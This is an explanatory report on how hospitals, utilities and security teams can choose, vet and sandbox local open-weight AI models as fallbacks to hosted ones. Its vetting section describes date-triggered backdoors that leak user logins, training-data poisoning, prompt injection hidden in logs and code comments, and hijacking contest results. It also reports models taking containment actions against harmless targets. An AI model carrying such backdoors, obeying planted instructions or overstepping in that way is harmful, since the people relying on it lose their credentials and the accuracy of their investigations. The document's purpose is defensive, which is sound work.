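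Anthropic's scheme requires data retention unless the customer has an exemption, which is a serious drawback when the logs contain passwords that still work. The team may also cut its internet connection to shut out an intruder, and would then lose access to every hosted model during the investigation. A local model avoids both problems, so this team should have one as well as vetted access. It could use the hosted model for routine searches for weaknesses, and the local one for live evidence and for investigations while offline.

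## Judging whether an open-weight model is capable enough

A local model covers more kinds of failure than any other fallback, but only if it can do the work. Several groups publish estimates of the capability gap between the best open-weight models and the best hosted ones, mostly in months. A hospital can't assume from a four-month gap that a local model would be nearly as good as the hosted one it uses now. The local model might be nearly as good at writing discharge letters but not at a long investigation of a break-in, and any model small enough to run on the hospital's own server may not be nearly as good at either.

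### Turning a score into months

To measure the gap, researchers give open-weight and hosted models the same test. They take the open model's score and find the first hosted model that did at least as well:

gap at release = date the weights became public − date a hosted model first reached that score

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, for its investigation. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, on 11 December 2025. On security tests alone, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months before it, on 5 February 2026.

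Other tests of the same model produced different results. The table adds Z.ai's own claim about programming, which CAISI quotes, and two comparisons. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

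| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closest hosted model | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, according to Z.ai | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| General index, Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short security tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Security tests, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General abilities, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

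Z.ai's figure is the least believable. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, so it was more than four months behind on that test.

A small difference in score can greatly change how many months an open-weight model appears to trail hosted ones, because hosted models improve in jumps. On Epoch AI's general index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, about five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5's score from August 2025, and the gap would have been more than eight months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means very little.

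The gap also grows after release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and that the same unchanged model was 93 days behind on 3 December. An operator that downloaded it on the first day and kept it for a year would have a copy 14 months behind. It would still write discharge letters as well as it did at the start, and those letters will probably be no harder to write in 2027.

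### The current estimates

Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index designed to compare older and newer models on one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323. Epoch AI has one index for general ability and another for security.

Two other estimates measure the length of the tasks that models can complete, in the hours a person would need to do them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 security tasks.

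| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Security, short and long tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, best Chinese model | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
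| Raschka, best American model | December 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Length of security tasks | 5.7 months |

An operator that will not use Chinese models should therefore start from the six-month figure. All of these estimates count from the public release of hosted models, but Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

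### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from whether the questions are public. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind hosted models on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. The researchers used about 110 measurements of the time between a hosted model first passing a given score, such as 50%, and an open model doing the same. The most likely explanation is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to do well on familiar tests.

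The private figure may be somewhat too high. Some testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services to keep their questions secret, and instead run open models through other companies, which sometimes run them badly. Some private questions have also been exposed to developers of hosted models, which could have raised those models' scores.

CAISI's results show both the effect of private questions and its limits. The scores below are percentages.

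| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Public | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| Turning flaws into exploits (ExploitBench) | Public | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | Public | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | Public | 98.6 | 100.0 |

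The two programming tests fit the explanation, since the gap was 36 points on private questions and 6 on public ones. But GLM-5.2 was also 31 points behind on the security puzzles, which are public. Difficulty seems to matter at least as much as whether the questions are private. When every model scores close to 100%, as in the mathematics test, the test can't show any gap that exists. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* similarly notes that older benchmarks suited the models of their time. The benchmarks that defined the leading models in 2023, for example, included simple multiple-choice questions.

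An operator's own past cases can serve as a private test because no developer has trained on them. For the same reason, a local model will probably do somewhat worse on them than its public scores suggest.

A single headline index can also mislead. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend of one such index and found that the gap between open-weight and closed models would disappear on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe it, because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

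Researchers do not agree on whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks also found that the gap had widened since January 2025. The evidence is too mixed to justify putting off buying a server in the hope that open models will soon catch up, or rushing to buy one because they might fall behind.

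### Short security tasks and long attacks

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as taking a program apart or breaking into a website. A data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest would usually need someone with ten years' experience in security. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

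For the second test, each model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, ending up level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hosted models for security. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same DeepSeek model was only 2.2 months behind, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*

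AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls, AISI also cannot tell whether it lacked a particular skill or lost track of its plan. Losing track would matter more to an investigator, who also has to remember on the third day what the first day's logs showed.

Incident response resembles the long attacks in that each step depends on earlier ones. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, had to put more than 17,000 actions in order. But an investigator who cannot decode one file can usually go on to the next, while an attacker who cannot get past one machine may be unable to continue. If an analyst decides what to examine and gives the model one file at a time, the job also becomes a series of short tasks, and the four-month gap is the better guide. If AI agents work through the log unattended, the team should expect the larger gap. A team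 that switches to a local model should therefore plan for analysts to spend more time supervising it, even though they have the least time to spare during an incident.

Measuring task length helps to show what a few months mean in practice. Mozilla estimates that the longest tasks hosted models can manage double in length every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months gives:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

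Hosted models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla's hosted benchmark, Opus 4.6, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Dividing by 1.74 gives just under seven hours for an open-weight model, so it would fail more than half of eight-hour tasks. Mozilla's conclusion that either kind of model will do for work under eight hours is therefore too generous. For an unattended investigation, even the hosted model's success rate is poor.

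The amount of computing a model is allowed to use can matter more than its age. When Lyptus Research raised the hosted GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured, that gain would otherwise take about ten months. If similar gains apply to open models, an operator whose server is too slow to give the model enough time could lose more capability from the slow server than from using an open model.

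Whether an open-weight model is capable enough also depends on the kind of security work. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 trailed on ExploitBench, 54.4% to 78.0%, and in a six-hour test it completed 130 attack-development tasks to Mythos 5's 247 (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). These are Z.ai's own figures. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym. A utility looking for known flaws in its own software needs a model that can find flaws more than one that can develop attacks, so it may lose less by using an open model than Epoch's six-to-seven-month gap suggests.

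The practical gap can be even smaller for defenders, because CAISI tested the hosted models with their outer filters switched off, and ordinary customers cannot switch those filters off.

These figures go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in security ability that AISI had seen. The institute warns that its July estimate does not predict whether open models will match them. Epoch's larger figure in October may partly reflect those jumps.

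### Clinical comparisons

Patients send hospitals many messages through online portals, and a few describe emergencies. The US hospital group Mass General Brigham tested six AI models on 1,303 such messages. *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one locally run model matched the cloud tools and that GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent messages.

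This is good evidence that a local model can do the job, but a hospital should ask what kind of mistakes such a model makes. Only about one message in ten was urgent, so a program that labelled every message routine would be right 90% of the time and miss all 134 emergencies. Suppose two models each make 120 mistakes on the same messages:

| Invented model | Urgent messages missed | Routine messages flagged | Accuracy |
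|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 118 | 90.8% |
| B | 60 | 60 | 90.8% |

With Model A, nurses lose some time reading 118 routine messages early, while Model B leaves 60 patients with urgent problems waiting. Reporting only accuracy would make the two models look equally good.

The number of urgent messages also limits what the test can show. GPT-5 missed none of the 134, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. If a local model missed three urgent messages that GPT-5 caught, and GPT-5 missed none that the local model caught, that would be weak evidence that GPT-5 was better. With two equally good models, all three misses would fall on the same model a quarter of the time. With six misses, that chance drops to about 3%. A hospital that wants to compare two models on emergencies should therefore collect a few hundred urgent messages and not worry about how many routine ones it has.

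Developers have released several stronger hosted models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but this matters less when choosing a fallback than when buying the best available tool. If GPT-5 was good enough to sort a hospital's messages, a local model that matches it is good enough too.

Open models have also done well at a simpler clinical task, identifying comorbidities (illnesses a patient has besides the main one). Yesil (2026) reports in *Open AI Models Match Commercial LLMs on Notes* that they were as accurate as hosted models such as GPT-4 and Claude. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so matching it is unimpressive by current standards. But the task mostly involves finding what a doctor has already written, so a stronger model may do little better.

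Here too, accuracy combines two kinds of error. If the model's list omits a patient's kidney disease, the omission could contribute to an overdose, while listing kidney disease the patient doesn't have could deny them a useful drug. Staff can quickly check a listed illness against the note, but to notice a missing one they have to read the whole note, which the model was meant to spare them. For this task, a hospital should therefore prefer a local model that lists some illnesses wrongly to one that leaves some out.

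*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that ran the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on its own premises and connected it to its patient records. In a one-month pilot, 64% of the 28 participating doctors used it every day, most commonly to summarise, look things up and draft notes. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it in five months, about three per person per month. Use is weaker evidence of capability than a test, because staff may keep using a tool whose mistakes they haven't noticed. Staff also sent less feedback once the tool became routine, so Yuksel recommends automatic monitoring.

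### Models a hospital can afford to run

The published gaps describe the largest open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on specialised data-centre chips. A hospital with a modest server would run a much smaller model, so the headline gap of three or four months does not apply to it.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best hosted models by a year or less. A year is probably a sensible starting assumption for a small hospital, although the estimate is now more than a year old. Mid-sized models fall in between. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights and was also released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's general index. A hosted OpenAI model had passed that score six months earlier, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 two days later. Qwen3-235B, which has about twice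 as many weights as gpt-oss-120b, had scored 145.8 in July.

Training a small model for one task can make up some of the difference. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 billion weights to rank patients' messages by urgency. These models scored 15 and 16 points higher at sorting an inbox than ordinary models of the same size. A hospital with one important task and someone able to train a model could gain more this way than by buying a larger server. It would have to retest the model's refusals and its performance on other tasks afterwards.

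Quantisation is another way to fit a model onto a smaller machine. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per weight instead of 16, and still reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Halving the bits therefore seems to have had little effect on performance, at least on science and mathematics questions. Operators short of memory often use fewer than 8 bits, and CAISI's results don't measure the loss at those levels. The operator should test the exact file it plans to run, at the same level of quantisation and on the same machine.

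### What a fallback has to beat

When a hosted model fails, the relevant comparison is between the local model and what staff would do without it. A local model that is a year behind the hosted one can still be worth having, as long as staff work faster with it and don't make serious mistakes more often than they would alone.

Discharge letters show how low the bar can be on speed. In the earlier example, a letter takes three minutes with the hosted model and ten by hand. Suppose staff also spend three minutes on each letter from the local model, and that when they reject one they write it again from scratch. If they reject a share q of the letters, then:

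average minutes per letter = 3 + 10q

This is less than ten when q is below 0.7, so the local model would save time even if staff threw away two letters in three, though they would probably stop using it well before that.

The standard for mistakes is stricter because the person checking will miss some. If 2% of the local model's letters contain a wrong dose and staff catch nine out of ten of those, one letter in 500 goes out with a wrong dose, or about one a day at this hospital. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often doctors make the same mistake by hand when they are tired and behind schedule. Few hospitals will know, but this one could find out by adding a third group to its test of hosted and local models, in which staff do a sample of the same tasks without a model. Without that group, the test would show that the local model is worse than the hosted one, as expected, but not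 whether it is worse than using no model.

How capable the model must be also depends on how staff use its output. If a local model sorts patients' messages by urgency and nurses still read all of them the same day, a mistake delays a reply by some hours. Without the model, nurses would read the messages in order of arrival, which is hardly better than random for finding emergencies, so even a mediocre model would help. If the model instead decides which messages nobody needs to read until Monday, a single missed emergency could kill someone. A hospital can therefore use a weaker model safely by giving it less authority during an outage than the hosted model normally has.

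This reasoning is less reliable when an attacker has a better model than the defender. Suppose an attacker's hosted or stolen model can find 40 flaws in a power company's software, and the company's local model finds the 25 easiest. Fixing those 25 is much better than fixing none, and it may stop attackers with weaker tools. But the stronger attacker still has 15 flaws left and needs only one. The company should therefore use the local model if it has nothing better, but it shouldn't assume that it is protected. It should look for flaws well before an emergency, using the strongest model it can get, through vetted access if necessary. If its hosted access fails for weeks, it should assume that it is falling behind attackers and take other precautions, such as disconnecting systems that don't need to be online.

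When a team investigates a break-in, its model has less need to match the intruder's. At Hugging Face, GLM-5.2 helped the team reconstruct most of what OpenAI's models had done. The investigators had the complete log, could try again when the model made a mistake, and could replace any password they were unsure about. One success does not prove that a weaker model can always reconstruct what a stronger one did, and a more capable intruder might conceal its actions better. But a local model several months behind can be good enough for this job, as long as the team has tested it on old cases and someone experienced reviews its output.

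## Vetting a downloaded model

A model can pass every capability test and still be unsafe to run. Someone may have tampered with the file or trained the model to misbehave in circumstances the tests didn't create. The model may also have faults that nobody intended, such as a tendency to obey instructions that an intruder left in a log. Checks before installation catch some of these problems, and the operator has to limit the harm from the rest by restricting what the model can do.

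### Six checks before use

1. Confirm the publisher and the file. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, point out that anyone can upload altered weights to a public site, where they collect thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond test scores. Versions with the refusals removed are especially risky, because a stranger has already changed the weights, and a security team may be tempted to download one in the middle of an incident. Take the file from the developer's own page and compare its fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents that changes if any part of the file does. Volunteers make many quantised copies, and these can't match the original's fingerprint. It is safer to use the developer's own quantised file or to quantise the original in-house.

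2. Avoid formats that can run code. Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide malicious code in a model file so that simply loading the model runs it. Files in Python's older "pickle" format can contain commands, whereas the "safetensors" format holds only the weights and their labels. Scan everything for malware, and leave off any setting that lets a download run its own programs.

3. Read the licence. Some developers write their own terms, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3, according to TechInformed. Check that the terms allow the organisation's intended use and any fine-tuning, and keep a dated copy with the weights.

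4. Isolate the model. Install it on a machine with no route to the internet and no real passwords. Weights can't open a connection, but the software that runs them can, and so can any tool the model controls. Record every attempt.

5. Test it. Start by reproducing a few of the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, because a large shortfall suggests a damaged file or a wrong setting. Then run the organisation's own cases, including some with hostile material.

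6. Freeze the version. Store the weights, the software that runs them, the settings and the test results together, and turn off automatic updates. If anyone changes the software, the quantisation or the weights, repeat the tests.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the operator has the file the publisher released. If the publisher trained a fault into the model, the fingerprint will still match.

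### Behaviour planted in training

An attacker can give a model a backdoor by training it to behave normally until a cue appears, such as a phrase or a date. Pallakonda and colleagues planted one in two small open-weight models that work as agents, carrying out tasks by issuing commands. Once the date reached a chosen year, the agents did what the user asked and also sent the user's login details elsewhere. This happened on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main test no reply mentioned it. The larger model's average score on 18 standard tests barely changed.

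A model with a hidden date trigger could pass an operator's tests in December and leak the operator's passwords in January. Repeating the tests with the machine's clock set forward would catch this kind of trigger, but not a trigger phrase that the operator didn't try.

An honest publisher can also release a poisoned model unknowingly. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean data the models were also trained on. An attacker might therefore only need to put text where a developer will collect it for training.

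In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for backdoors. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples an attacker used to train them, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data and picks out recurring phrases. It then tests whether each phrase dominates the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable, and uses the results to rank the likely triggers.

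The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Those figures cover backdoors that produce one fixed response. Microsoft says backdoors with more open-ended effects, such as making a model write insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The largest model in the trial had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. Because the trial included only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five.

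Suppose one in 1,000 comparable downloads has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of them, a clean scan lowers the chance to about one in 8,000. If it catches only 20% of a subtler but equally common kind, a clean scan lowers the chance of that kind only to one in 1,250. The scan is worth running, but a clean result is much weaker evidence against faults the scanner wasn't designed to find.

Other methods also give partial answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was tested on a poisoned model with a known trigger. It listed prompts close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. A team with that result would have reason to suspect the model had been poisoned but couldn't prove it.

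Monitoring a model's internal activity as it runs looks more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that such monitors scored above 0.99 out of 1 at detecting that a planted behaviour was about to start. They worked without information about the trigger, but the researchers tested them only on models poisoned for the experiment.

If a team finds a backdoor, it should discard the model. Microsoft notes that Anthropic tried several kinds of safety training on poisoned models and that the planted behaviour survived.

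### Insecure code and censorship

A model's work can also get worse in particular contexts without anyone planning it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of the full-size open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The security company combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of the opening instructions and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. Without added context, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, although the location had nothing to do with the task.

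Each variation produced 250 answers, so the increase is about 20 extra flawed programs. As the most extreme result of 121 variations, it could be partly luck, and the AI grader was right about 91% of the time when checked against a human. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement also made the code significantly less secure. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line may have taught it negative associations with those names, which then affected unrelated work.

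A utility in Ohio has little reason to mention Tibet in its instructions. Its larger problem is that 19% of programs had flaws even when the instructions contained no trigger, so someone has to review the code anyway. The utility can also run its own programming tasks with and without its name, location and customers in the instructions, to see whether the share of flawed programs changes.

Political censorship is easier to detect. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. The underlying rates are less striking than the ratio. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated these narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Using a larger set of questions,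 CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

Chinese models also differ from one another. Reviewers for *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) read four models' answers to the same 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen gave the Party's framing in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 78%, while Z.ai's GLM model was mostly factual. This matters little for discharge letters, but the Party's framing could seriously mislead an analyst who tracks Chinese hackers or a clinic that writes reports for asylum seekers.

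An operator checking for censorship should test in the languages its staff work in and use more than a handful of questions. In one part of the same study, Kimi K2 appeared to treat Chinese political questions differently from comparable Western ones, with a gap of 88 percentage points on eight questions. The gap shrank to nine points on 32 questions.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it can follow instructions that appear in the material. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in an email, document or piece of code. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking when it makes an agent take an action.

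In most office work, an attacker first has to get such text in front of the model. When a security investigation starts, the intruder's text is already in the logs, because security systems record what intruders send. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) explains that a message in an intruder's request goes into the log and then into the model's input. The investigators can't simply leave it out, because it is part of the evidence.

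Attackers have begun trying to mislead AI systems that check code for malware. Check Point Research analysed malware from June 2025 that contained a message telling any AI system to report the file as harmless, but the AI model flagged both the malware and the message. In March 2026 Cloudflare found scripts written to mislead its AI-based detection (*Adversarial deception*, 2026). The company then tested seven models with 18,400 requests. Misleading comments could change a model's verdict, although very large numbers of them had less effect on some models, according to techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*.

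The largest comparison of models is a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attack generally succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply showed no sign of it. Every model failed at least some of the time. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% against the open-weight Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open-weight models were generally weaker, but Gemini's result shows that a hosted model isn't necessarily safer. The organisers have since repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so an operator should look for newer results on the model it is considering.

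In CAISI's tests, open-weight models differed widely in how well they resisted malicious instructions. In 2025 it found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading US models. In July 2026 it hid 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2 in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system kept refining its attack, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as US hosted ones.

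Small models may be much easier to mislead. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten open-weight programming models with 3 to 13 billion weights, small enough to run on a modest server. When comments in the code contained instructions to write something insecure, the models did so about 85% of the time.

The contest probably overstates the risk from a typical intruder, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they needed to cause. But an intruder who knows which open-weight model a team uses can download it and practise on it for as long as they like, so an operator should avoid advertising which model it uses.

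An intruder can also leave many messages, so a low success rate per message isn't enough. If each of 50 messages had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 22%. At 4.8% each, it would be 91%. These figures are rough because similar messages would tend to fail together.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that no existing test measures whether an instruction in the evidence changes the investigation's conclusion, which is the outcome that matters most to an investigator. A team can run a simple test itself by taking an old case with a known answer, adding a message to the evidence that tells the model to leave out one affected machine, and comparing the reports with and without the message.

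### What a hosted customer can check

F5, a network security company, notes that users of an open-weight model can't verify how its developer trained it. F5 adds that, in theory, the same concern applies to hosted US models. Customers of a hosted model can check less, but they have a supplier to hold responsible.

| Check | Downloaded model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Test it on the organisation's own cases | Yes | Yes |
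| Inspect each command before it runs | Yes | Yes, if the customer controls the tools |
| Confirm that the model hasn't changed | Yes, by its fingerprint | Depends on the provider's word |
| Scan the weights for backdoors | Yes, with gaps | No |
| Read the model's full reasoning | Usually | Usually not |
| Hold the supplier to a contract | Rarely | Usually |

CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 itself, so it could read the model's reasoning. The model refused 45% of programming requests for Falun Gong, and the reasoning showed that it had sometimes written a detailed plan before refusing. A customer using a hosted version would typically have seen only the refusal.

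No known method can prove that either kind of model has no backdoor. Nobody can try every input, and inspecting the weights reveals only patterns that researchers have learned to recognise. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites theoretical work on backdoors designed to be undetectable. Vetting can therefore reveal good reasons to reject a model, but an operator has only limited reason to trust a model that passes.

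### Grounds for rejecting a model

Any of these results should rule a model out:

- The fingerprint doesn't match, or nobody can establish who published the file.
- The file contains malware, or loads only by running code that the organisation hasn't reviewed.
- The licence prohibits the intended use.
- The model scores far below the developer's published results, and no wrong setting explains it.
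- A scan finds a trigger that produces harmful behaviour when staff try it.
- The model issues a harmful command that nothing in the request or test material explains, such as sending out a password file. One confirmed case is enough.

Other faults should rule a model out only for certain work. If publicly known hijacking attacks succeed, the team shouldn't use the model on evidence or let it control tools, since better candidates such as GLM-5.2 exist. The same model might still be fine for summarising the hospital's own guidelines. If a model writes worse code when the instructions mention the organisation or its customers, the team shouldn't use it to write their software. But a team that rejected every model an expert could hijack would have no models left, because all 13 in the contest failed.

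### Limiting harm from a missed fault

Cutting off the network is the most useful safeguard because it works even if nobody has found the fault. The agents in *SilentCall* could not have sent passwords from a machine with no outbound connection. They could still have deleted files or written a false report, so the model should work on read-only copies of the evidence and have no working passwords.

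A person should also approve any action on live systems. The techtrenches.dev article describes OpenSec, a test in which four leading models responded to simulated incidents containing hostile instructions. GPT-5.2 took steps to contain the threat in every incident, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 62.5% of incidents, with a false-positive rate of 45%. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against many harmless targets. In a hospital, such a mistake could disconnect a working ward system.

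If the model has to issue commands, software can check each one first. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small program screens every command and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. In their test, the monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were the same, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a different attack. The monitor's language model has only 2 billion weights and could run on the operator's own server.

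Analysts should check the model's conclusions against the evidence, because a hijacked model's summary may look normal. The team can require the model to cite the log entry behind each finding. Analysts should look hardest at what the model has dismissed, because an intruder may still be on a machine it wrongly clears. If it wrongly reports a stolen password, the team only wastes a few minutes replacing the password.

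A second model can help find such omissions, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. If the data may leave the organisation, a more resistant hosted model is the better choice of second model. Otherwise, an analyst should read part of the raw log before seeing the model's report.

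## Weighing dependence on foreign suppliers

A downloaded model can pass every check and still come from a country that the operator, or its government, would rather not depend on. So can a hosted model, or the chips in the operator's own server. Governments call this a problem of sovereignty but rarely define the word. In *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, Szczepanski (2026) reports that the EU's proposed law on cloud computing and AI uses it 72 times without defining it. An operator can make the word more useful by asking who controls the data, the service, the model and the chips.

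### What a local model secures

| What to control | How a foreign company or government could interfere | Does a local open-weight model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Read requests, or demand the provider's copies | Yes, requests stay on site |
| Service | Switch it off or exclude some customers | Yes, the local copy keeps running |
| Model | Shape what it learns, or stop publishing new ones | Partly, since the operator can keep and retrain its copy but cannot build the next one |
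| Chips | Refuse to sell new ones | No, though chips the operator owns keep working |

An operator can depend on foreign suppliers for some parts of an AI system and not others. The European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B on its own premises controls its data and its service, but Alibaba, a Chinese company, trained the model. A hospital that used a French model through an American cloud company would have a European model but would depend on a foreign company to handle its data and run the service.

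Storing data in Europe does not guarantee access to a US company's model. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, European customers lost access wherever their data was stored, because the US order applied to the company.

### The reaction to the June suspension

Two days after that order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added (Gillies and Ma's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026)). The next day the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She urged lawmakers to pass a package of measures to reduce dependence on American and Asian technology (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security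 risk'* (2026)).

Both governments had made their plans before the suspension. The European Commission published its package on 3 June, and on 4 June Canada launched a strategy that included a "sovereign AI foundation", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026). The suspension then gave them an example of the risk of depending on foreign suppliers. European experts described it as a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

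The harm to foreign customers was modest, since they could still use Anthropic's older models. But some US organisations got Mythos 5 back while everyone else waited.

Carney's advice is sound, but a second American provider would not help a Canadian hospital if the US government barred foreigners from all the leading American models. In that case, the hospital would need a provider outside the United States or a model on its own server.

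### The prosecutor's email account

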